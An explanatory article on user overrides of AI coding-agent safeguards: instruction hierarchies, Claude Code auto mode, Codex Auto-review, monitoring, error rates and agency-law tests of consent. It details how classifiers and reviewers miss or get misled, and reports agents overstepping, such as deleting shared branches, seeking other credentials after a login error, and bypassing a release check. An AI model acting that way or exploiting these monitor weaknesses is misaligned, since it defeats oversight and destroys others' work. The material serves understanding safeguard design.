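# When a user tells an AI agent to continue after a safeguard has stopped it

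## What happens when a safeguard stops an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act on a computer as well as write text. People use agents to change code, book travel, sort email and run long jobs on company servers. Some of these actions do lasting damage when they go wrong, so the companies that supply agents add safeguards. A safeguard is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can block an action or stop a task. Safeguards sometimes block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, and a user waiting for the work will often tell the agent to carry on. An override is a person's decision to let a blocked action go ahead.

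An agent works in a loop. The model writes a message to a tool (a tool call), such as a command to delete a file. A program runs the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its next message. This repeats until the model hands control back to the user. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse (OpenAI, 2025).

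### Who gives the agent its instructions

An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should act on. There are usually three: the developer, which trains the model; the operator, which builds a product on the model and sets that product's rules; and the user, who asks for the work. Anthropic lists the same three for its Claude models. Confusingly, OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer". One person can be both operator and user, as when a programmer builds a tool and then uses it.

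Because principals can disagree, OpenAI ranks their instructions in five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can lift them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Operators' instructions come next, then users' instructions, and last come guidelines, which are defaults that even a hint from the context can override. Tool results, web pages and quoted documents have no authority unless a principal grants them some. In OpenAI's examples, a hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted overrides the policy against abuse, because that policy is only a default.

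A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority. If a user first says to leave the server alone and then says to go ahead, the agent should follow the second message. But repeating an instruction doesn't let it override one from a higher level, because a user's tenth demand has the same rank as the first. OpenAI also tells its models not to let a user's arguments, including claims that people will die, change how they read a higher-ranking rule.

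OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. One change that matters for blocked actions is that the duty to control side effects, such as deletions the user did not expect, moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

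A ranking like this guides training but does not guarantee behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the new edition. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains a similar warning about Claude. This is a good reason to have checks that do not depend on the model behaving well.

### Four kinds of safeguard

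The simplest check is a fixed permission rule. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts. A built-in list allows harmless tools, such as those for reading and searching files. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, since the user can review them later in the version history. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they depend only on the form of an action, so a rule about deletion treats an abandoned experiment and a colleague's month of work the same way.

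Actions that the rules do not settle go to a classifier, a second model that assesses each action before it runs. In auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. An action does not pass merely because it relates to the user's goal, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the boundary. The task continues unless there are too many denials.

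OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The monitor looks for problems in consequential actions, such as transfers of sensitive data or destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. How much it can do depends on how the operator connects to the model. For some requests it can stop further work, for others it can only alert the operator, and it doesn't cover requests made through one of OpenAI's interfaces.

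This arrangement means the agent doesn't have to wait before every action, but an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that the system registered a block, not that the agent's work stopped. OpenAI therefore tells operators to send no further actions, keep the records, and have the responsible person review any changes already made.

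The timing also changes what "continue" means. When a classifier blocks a deletion, the files are still there, and overriding the block would let the agent delete them. But a monitor may stop a task after half the files are already gone, so someone has to check the system's state before deciding whether to continue.

The last kind of check is the model's own refusal. It sits inside the agent, so it is not strictly a safeguard, although it can prevent the same harm. It relies on the same judgement that may have gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of an agent that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". An agent that misreads the request that badly would have no reason to refuse. OpenAI wants behaviour closer to its email example, in which the model, told to delete old promotions, points out that mistakes would be hard to undo and offers to archive the messages.

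None of these checks is a principal, so a block has no authority of its own. Its authority comes from the party that put it there, and it holds because the software does not run the command. In Claude Code, the model receives the denial as a tool result, a type of text that has no authority by default in OpenAI's ranking. The user's explicit consent can lift a soft block, such as one of Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, but not a hard one. OpenAI, for instance, provides no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped.

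### False alarms and misses

A flag is a safeguard's signal that an action may be unsafe or unauthorised. A block is a flag that also prevents the action or stops the task. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless action, and a miss is a dangerous action that the safeguard doesn't flag. Any safeguard that has to judge intentions will make both errors, and reducing one usually increases the other.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

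| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 in 10,000 calls to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a version built on another model could do better or worse.

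Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that one action in a thousand is dangerous (Anthropic publishes no such figure). Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would catch about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about two blocks in three would be correct. A user who assumes that a block is a false alarm may therefore be right most of the time in one kind of work and wrong most of the time in another, and the block itself gives little indication of which case applies.

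OpenAI tells operators that a flag from its monitor means the agent's actions need review. A flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent acted against instructions. The absence of a flag does not establish that the actions were safe either, and OpenAI advises operators to keep human approval for consequential actions.

### "Just do it"

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores files and their history, and they develop changes on separate lines called branches. Each programmer has a local copy of the repository, and the team shares another on a server. Deleting a branch from the server removes it for the whole team, and any work on it that nobody has copied elsewhere may be lost.

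A user asks a coding agent to "clean up the repository". The agent lists the branches, picks out the ones that look old, and tries to delete them from the shared server, but a classifier blocks the command. The user, who wants to finish for the day, writes "just do it".

Most of this story matches a real incident, though the impatient reply is a plausible addition. In a case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent selected branches on the server by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic explains that auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

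The reply gives consent without specifying which branches to delete. It also doesn't show that the user knows the deletion would reach the shared server or has any right to remove a colleague's work. Anthropic's classifier has trouble with the same gap between general consent and permission for a specific act. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a general request or an earlier approval as sufficient permission. Since the classifier receives the user's messages, "just do it" becomes part of its evidence if the agent tries again.

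The agent could obey and try the deletion again. This saves trouble if the block was a false alarm, but otherwise the team loses work because of a three-word instruction. Refusing protects the branches, but it leaves the job undone and may tempt the user to run the command by hand, with no check at all. The agent could also find a safer way to tidy the repository, perhaps by deleting only local branches whose changes are already in the main code, or by listing the branches on the server with their owners so that the user can choose. Or it could send the user to a proper override, such as a prompt that names the exact branches or a request to the server's administrator.

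These replies can be combined. A different command that makes the same deletion doesn't count as a safer way, which is why Anthropic warns the agent against workarounds in its denial message. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI added a similar rule to its new Model Spec, which says a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

So far the agent has been acting on an instruction, but an agent can also keep pursuing a blocked outcome when nobody has asked it to, and researchers test for that separately. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent ran into a login error and began looking for other credentials instead of asking for permission. It had no message to interpret, so the fault lay in what it did unprompted, whereas the dispute in the repository example is over how far the user's authority reaches. The two problems can also occur together. Suppose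 the user writes "just do it", the classifier blocks the deletion again, and the agent then removes the branches by another route that the user never mentioned. Anyone investigating the incident would have to look at both the user's request for the deletion and the agent's choice of route.

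## How deployed agents let a user override a block

In the repository example, the user tries to override a block by typing "just do it" into the chat. Whether that can work depends on the product. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate command for approving a blocked action. Claude Code's classifier reads the chat and can accept a sufficiently specific message as consent. OpenAI's misalignment monitor stops the whole conversation, which the user can restart in some OpenAI products but not others.

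### Codex Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. In the ordinary setting, it can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands there. It has to request approval to do anything more. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second agent, the reviewer, instead of to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, as of May 2026, says that this changes only who reviews the requests and leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

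A request goes to the reviewer when the agent tries to use a blocked network connection, edit files outside the project, run a command with wider permissions or open a new website. Routine work inside the sandbox doesn't need review. Deleting a branch from a shared server requires the network, so the agent in the repository example would have to ask if network access were off.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI gave this job to a separate agent because the main agent's training rewards it for completing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run. It receives the exact action and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results,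 but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This is more than Claude Code's classifier receives, and some of it comes from the agent under review. During testing, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands that the user had not authorized. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these cases but do not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex passes the reviewer's reason to the agent, with instructions not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. The instructions allow the agent to continue only with a materially safer alternative. If it has none, it must stop and ask the user.

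Many denials never reach the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and it stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted its users 720 times. Seven denials are too few to give a reliable rate, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex reaches an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials in OpenAI's internal use.

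Codex limits how many denials an agent can receive in one turn, which is the work it does between one user message and the next. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex shows a warning and interrupts the turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless and dangerous requests might never reach three in a row. It would still reach the ten-in-50 limit if denials were frequent enough. OpenAI adopted the automatic stop partly to discourage agents from gaming the reviewer. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

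In Codex, the user can override a denial with the command `/approve`, which opens a list of up to ten recent denials from the conversation, and the user picks one. Codex then adds an approval marker for that exact action to the conversation. OpenAI calls the marker "developer-scoped". Since OpenAI usually calls the operator the developer, this presumably means that the marker ranks above an ordinary user message.

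The approval covers one retry in the same context. If a user approves a blocked command to delete three named branches, a command to delete a fourth would need its own approval. The retry also goes back to the reviewer, which now has the user's decision as part of the evidence. Choosing an action from the list is strong evidence of consent, but the reviewer can still deny the retry if its policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

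An ordinary chat message can also affect the outcome, because the reviewer considers the user's intent and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. `/approve` has the advantage of tying consent to a particular command. If the user writes "just do it" instead, the reviewer has to work out what "it" refers to, and the legitimacy of the override depends a good deal on that interpretation.

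Which denials are final depends on who writes the reviewer's policy. An individual can replace the default policy with their own, but a company's managed policy takes precedence over an employee's. The same denial might therefore be a hard block for an employee and a soft one for someone working alone. The exact limits may have changed since May. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, mentions that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

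### Claude Code auto mode

Auto mode began as an option, but Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November, it was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. At Gusto, a payroll software company, auto mode's classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

Before the classifier sees an action, Claude Code checks it against permission rules that the user or their company has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a prompt, and most allow rules let it run. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the classifier's own rules in four tiers:

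1. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has asked for. The built-in rule covers sending private data outside.
2. Soft-deny rules block risky actions that consent can still clear. One example is force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to soft-deny rules, for instance for releases to a test system that resets every night.
4. The user's explicit intent clears any remaining soft block, provided that a message directly and specifically describes the action Claude is about to take.

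Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic's November documentation is stricter about wording. The user's message must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch, so "you can force-push" does not clear the block. The built-in rule on destructive repository changes also covers deleting branches from the server, and it requires the user to name the operation and its target. In the repository example, "just do it" should therefore leave the block in place, while "delete the branch old-login from the server" could clear it.

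For some actions, the user's approval has to be more specific. If Claude wants to save a change to an automated build that would send a password outside the company each time the build runs, the user has to name that effect, not just give permission to save the change. Before Claude can put material from a sensitive file, such as a store of login keys, into a shared repository, the user has to name both the source and the destination. These requirements make it harder for someone to approve a harmless-sounding step without noticing its effect.

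Claude can resolve some other blocks without the user. The classifier blocks a deletion command if the target is given as a variable whose value it can't find, because it can't determine what the command would delete. Claude can resolve this by reissuing the command with the exact path.

An approval in the chat normally covers one action, and the classifier will block the next one unless the user has said the approval is standing. A user who doesn't want to approve a routine action every time can add an allow rule to their settings. A restriction stated in the chat lasts until the user lifts it in a later message. If the user writes "don't push", for example, the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow, and Claude cannot lift the restriction by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens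 long conversations, so the restriction can disappear along with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that has to hold reliably.

The user can also approve a blocked action from a list, which Anthropic called "Recently denied" in September and "Recently blocked" by November. In the September version, the user marks an action for retry, and Claude Code then sends the model a message permitting it to try that tool call again. The list shows Claude's description of each shell command, so the user has to open the conversation record to see the command itself. The description can leave out details that matter for consent, such as which branches "remove old branches" would delete.

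### Repeated denials in Claude Code

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change either threshold. The total accumulates across the session and resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers the pause, unlike the counts in Codex, which apply to a single turn.

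Such limits are useful because every attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real cases of overstepping. If an agent tried three times and each attempt were independent, at least one would get through about 43% of the time. In a real session, the classifier's input is much the same each time, so the attempts aren't independent and the true figure is probably lower, though it would still be above 17%.

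Claude Code also blocks the action when the classifier fails. For example, if another safety check rejects the classifier's request, Claude Code does not run the command, but it doesn't count the denial towards the thresholds or add the action to the list of recent blocks. In sessions where Anthropic's servers review actions, Claude Code can stop the turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict.

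The pause relies on someone being there to answer, but programmers also run Claude Code unattended, for example overnight or as one step in an automatic build. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a threshold. By November, it no longer did. The blocked action still does not run, but Claude keeps working, so an overnight job can finish whatever doesn't depend on that action. The drawback is that an agent can keep trying to reach the blocked outcome, whereas Codex would interrupt its turn.

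That applies to unattended runs in which nobody has supplied a program to answer permission prompts. If there is such a program, it answers them in place of a person. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and in Manual mode Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate procedure for the most destructive deletions, such as removing the user's home folder or the folder Claude is working in. When it recognises one of these in auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and suggests an alternative to Claude. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. Outside the terminal, auto mode denies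 them without a prompt. No allow rule can approve these deletions in advance, so someone has to be present to approve each command. The check doesn't recognise every dangerous deletion.

### What Claude Code users cannot override

In auto mode, users cannot override a hard-deny rule by sending a message in the chat, but the person who controls the settings may be able to remove the rule. Users can turn off the built-in hard-deny rules once they have added a rule of their own to the hard-deny list. They cannot remove rules that their company supplies through managed settings.

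Claude Code combines the company's rules with the employee's, and allow rules create exceptions to soft-deny rules, so an employee's allow rule can cancel the company's soft-deny rule. Anthropic warns that the combination is not a hard policy boundary. For actions that must never run, it tells companies to put a deny rule in the managed settings, where it takes effect before the classifier evaluates the action. Neither the user's consent nor the classifier can lift that rule. However, according to the November documentation, an extension the user has installed can still approve some calls that a deny rule would block.

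The agent should not be able to grant itself an override either. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface, which Anthropic treats as the agent changing its own permissions. A similar problem arises when Claude delegates part of a job to another agent. Claude's instructions take the place of the user's messages in that agent's conversation, so everything in them looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare them with what the user asked for.

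### Misalignment monitoring

OpenAI introduced its misalignment monitor for outside customers with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as an extra layer of protection in case the model's training fails, modelled on the system OpenAI uses for its own agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

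In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor may pause a chat and let the user decide whether to continue. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the user should open "Review findings", read the explanation, and compare it with what they wanted and what the agent has recently done. If the option to continue is available and they believe the actions were safe and in line with their instructions, they can resume the chat. If they can't tell, they should leave the task stopped. The monitor stays active after the chat resumes and can pause it again over another concern.

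This approval is much broader than the one in Codex Auto-review, where the user chooses a command from a list. It lets the agent resume the whole task, including steps it hasn't yet proposed. The monitor may have stopped the agent partway through the cleanup, so the user should also check whether any branches have already been deleted from the server.

In other cases OpenAI ends the chat and the user cannot resume it. This can happen on mobile devices, or when the customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep the content of requests. OpenAI says it can't provide a detailed explanation in these cases and recommends reviewing the work the agent has already done. The missing explanation may be the reason for ending the chat, though OpenAI doesn't say so, because a user who can't read the findings has little basis for deciding that the alarm was false.

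The same applies to conversations through the API, which operators use to build their own products. OpenAI tells operators not to retry the blocked work automatically and suggests building a screen where users can review what the agent did. The review may help someone repair the damage or work out what went wrong, but it won't reopen the conversation. Even if the user and the operator are both certain that the alarm was false, neither can continue from where the agent stopped.

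Whether this monitor's block is soft or hard depends largely on where the user encounters it, rather than on how severe the suspected action is. The same destructive change could lead to a pause in ChatGPT on a desktop computer and a final stop on a phone.

### The three procedures compared

The table shows the usual procedure in each system. It leaves out changes of mode and commands that the user runs personally.

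| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode | OpenAI misalignment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The user approves a retry, and the reviewer then makes the final decision | The classifier judges whether the user has consented; after repeated blocks, the user decides at a prompt | The user, if OpenAI offers continuation; otherwise the stop is final |
| What the approval covers | One exact action | The action the user named, or a wider pattern if the user grants standing approval | Further work in the conversation |
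| Whether it expires | After one retry in the same context | After one action, unless it is a standing approval | No stated time limit, but the monitor can pause the chat again |
| Whether the system checks the action again | Yes, and the reviewer can deny it again | Yes, when the user consents in the chat; an approval at a prompt settles the matter | The monitor keeps watching but does not hold each action for review |
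| What the user cannot override | Denials that the reviewer's policy does not let users overrule | Hard-deny rules in the classifier, and deny rules in managed settings | Ended chats and stopped API conversations |

Of the three agents, Codex gives the narrowest approval, and only Codex sends an action back to the same reviewer after the user has formally approved it. The second review protects against a user who picks the wrong item or doesn't understand the command. But the reviewer can also make the same mistake twice, which may leave the user no way to get past a false alarm within Auto-review. Claude Code's prompt avoids this problem by letting the user decide, but it relies on the user reading the command. Anthropic has tested how well people do this, and they did poorly.

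Overriding a soft block is also more convenient in Claude Code, where one well-worded sentence in the conversation is often enough. A Codex user has to open a list and select the action. This extra step takes a few seconds and removes most of the doubt about which action the user meant, whereas in Claude Code the classifier has to determine that.

### Leaving the protected mode

A user who can't get an override can often avoid the check. Anthropic says that to run an action blocked by a hard-deny rule, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A Claude Code user can switch from auto mode to Manual mode with a single key combination, then see the command in a prompt and decide whether to run it. A user with the necessary access can also open an ordinary terminal and type the command that deletes the branches.

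Claude Code also has a mode that skips nearly all prompts and checks. Users have to enable it when they start the program, and the first time they do, a warning requires them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments where Claude cannot damage the main system, but many people use it outside them. In figures from around June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. Codex has an equivalent called Full access. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") warns that Full access lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval, which greatly increases the risk of lost or leaked data. Companies can disable these modes for their employees.

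A block can be useful even when the user could easily override it or type the same command themselves, because in many cases the user never wanted the blocked action. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do next. In another incident, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units of software on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. Blocks like these keep the agent's choices from taking effect before a person has considered them.

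When the user does want the action, the block makes them approve or run the specific command instead of letting the agent act on a general wish. A user who switches to Manual mode and approves the deletion of three named branches has at least had the chance to read the names. If the user runs the command personally, it is also clearer afterwards who did what.

An override for one action also leaves the rest of the session protected. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user three times. A user annoyed by those three interruptions who switched to Full access would have removed the review from all 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason for building Auto-review: people who face too many prompts switch to Full access, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules that let almost anything through. Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because its engineers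 were moving towards skipping the checks entirely. A workable override can make the whole system safer, even if it lets some mistakes through, because fewer people will turn the safeguard off.

Changing modes doesn't remove every limit. The server that holds a shared repository can protect important branches, and Anthropic notes that this protection still applies when Claude Code allows a push. If the server's administrator has forbidden the deletion of a branch, the server will refuse the command whether it comes from Claude in auto mode, Claude with every prompt switched off, or the user directly. For work that belongs to other people, a company is better off putting the final check on the server, because the person asking for the override doesn't control it.

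## What makes an override legitimate

Whether an override is legitimate depends on who made the decision, what they knew and what exactly they agreed to, not on whether the alarm was false or how things turned out. A programmer who knowingly deletes months of their own work may regret it, but the decision was theirs to make. If someone with no right to approve a deletion approves one, the override is illegitimate even if nobody needed the files.

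An override is legitimate if it meets five conditions:

1. The person has authority over whatever the action puts at risk.
2. The person names the specific action.
3. The person knows the risk.
4. The consent covers this occasion.
5. No higher-ranking principal has ruled the action out.

No single document lists all five. They combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their systems with the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The legal rules come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a summary of American law that judges often consult. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who have both agreed to it, so it doesn't govern software directly. But courts have long had to decide whether someone acting for another person had permission, and their tests apply fairly well to AI agents.

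Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that its principal wants it to, and that belief is based on what the principal has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a text for law students, lists the same two requirements. An agent that guesses what a user would want has no actual authority. But the test covers only what passes between the agent and its principal. If a user lies convincingly about owning some files, the agent may have no doubt that the user wants them deleted, but the user still has no right to them.

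Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of the constitution, *Claude's new constitution*, emphasises the reasons behind the company's intentions. The rules of Claude Code's classifier are more useful for determining the exact words that count as consent to a blocked action.

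### Authority over the thing at risk

In many repositories, every team member can delete a branch from the server. Having that access doesn't show that the colleague who wrote the code agreed to lose it. Only the owner of the work, or someone entitled to decide for the owner, has the authority to approve the deletion. In agency law, an agent must follow lawful instructions from its principal and from people the principal has designated, so a team could let its lead decide which branches to delete.

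Nobody can create this authority just by claiming it. The law recognises apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal, but the Restatement requires that belief to trace back to something the principal said or did, such as giving the person a job title.

An AI agent is often badly placed to check whether an override is legitimate. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that an operator reaches through the API can't know whether there is a separate user. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. In one of the spec's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page. An attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor login and give outside accounts administrator access. The agent should point these out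 and ask whether the user means them to be followed. The user approved the page without knowing what it said, and anyone who can edit the page can change what the approval seems to cover.

Anthropic guards against a similar problem in Claude Code, where the classifier ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder. Otherwise, a downloaded repository or a build step could grant itself permissions. The classifier accepts the user's personal settings, the company's managed settings, and settings supplied by whoever starts the program.

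The classifier has much more difficulty telling who owns something, because it doesn't receive the results of Claude's commands. If Claude looks up who last worked on each branch, the answer never reaches the classifier. Anthropic leaves results out mainly to protect the classifier from malicious text, but acknowledges that if Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

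In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else. But if the user had typed the name of a colleague's job by mistake, the request would have been specific, and the classifier would have had little basis for blocking it.

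The built-in rule on deleting branches from a server has the same weakness, since it has no separate test of ownership. Ownership does count for Claude's own work, so Claude may reword the description of a commit (a saved set of changes) if it visibly created that commit in the same session. For other people's work, the classifier largely has to rely on what the user says.

### Naming the action

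A principal doesn't have to spell out every step. Open Casebook illustrates this with someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't need to authorise using a half-inch socket, but hasn't authorised opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts is somewhere in between. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority covers actions that the principal's words designate or imply, and people can disagree about what those words imply.

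Coding agents routinely rely on implied authority. A request to fix a bug implies permission to read files, edit code and run tests, and an agent that asked about each step would be useless. So it makes sense to require the user to name an action only when that action could do serious or lasting harm.

Claude Code's classifier lets most of the agent's own choices go ahead because they match no block rule. When an action does match one, a general request from the user isn't enough to allow it. Neither is "can we fix this?", which the classifier should read as a question. In one case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The user had asked for the release but hadn't agreed to skip the check, which protected shared systems.

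The October 2026 rewrite of the Model Spec makes the line between implied and unauthorised steps more important. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This freedom lets a model with good judgement fill in the missing steps of a task correctly more often, but a model with poor judgement could use it to conclude that the user must also have wanted something deleted.

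A user can name a group of actions in advance. OpenAI's 2025 edition describes an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to ask. In one example, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent first lists the flights, the hotel area, local transport, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm. Once the user confirms, it can make several bookings without asking again. If it can't finish the job within those limits, it has to go back to the user, even if exceeding them looks like a good deal.

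The same approach would suit the repository. The user could let the agent delete local branches whose changes are already in the main code, but require it to ask before touching the server. This permission is fairly broad but leaves little doubt about what it covers.

### Knowing the risk

The Restatement's most detailed rule on informed consent applies to disloyal conduct, such as an agent using the principal's property for its own purposes. The principal's consent excuses this only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed all the facts that it knew or should have known would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. If an agent were deleting a branch from a shared server, those facts would include that the deletion affects the whole team, that the server may hold the only copy of some work, and who last added to the branch.

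The agent doesn't have to explain these facts if the principal has indicated that they already know them or don't wish to know them. An impatient user could therefore waive the explanation. But the Restatement also requires the consent to concern a specific act or transaction, or a specified type that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A user who writes "I don't care about the details, just do it" has waived the explanation without specifying what the agent may do.

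Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, the model should also inform the user's decision without replacing it. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, it can mention that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. A blocked agent therefore shouldn't assume that the user would approve if they knew more and then act as though they had approved.

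Existing products don't always give the user enough information to meet this condition. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason shown for a blocked action is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so the user has to work out the danger from the command. According to Anthropic, the classifier scores the action on an internal severity scale and doesn't write an explanation. Some sessions use a model that adds a short explanation, which Anthropic advises users to treat as a hint.

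The reviewer in Codex gives a reason with each denial. Trębacz and colleagues write that it considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action. If the user reads the reason and then approves the action, that approval is better evidence of informed consent than the original request, which they may have written without thinking about the risk. The `/approve` command helps because it works only after a denial. However, a user who approves an action without reading the reason is no better informed than before.

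### Consent for this occasion

Actual authority can end without anyone withdrawing it. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. A principal can also revoke it at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice.

OpenAI applies the same idea in an example from the new edition of its Model Spec, where an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if a supplier's bank details have changed (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, "OpenAI's Model Spec now regulates remembering"). The user's standing permission hasn't expired, but changed details could mean fraud, which the user probably didn't have in mind when giving it. Under the new edition, models also shouldn't treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user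 says it is one.

The 2025 edition went further and required every scope of autonomy to include a time limit, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. OpenAI also required an agent that passed work to other agents to make sure they kept to the same scope and obeyed any later request to stop. Otherwise, an agent could extend an old permission by handing the job to another agent that hadn't been told about the change.

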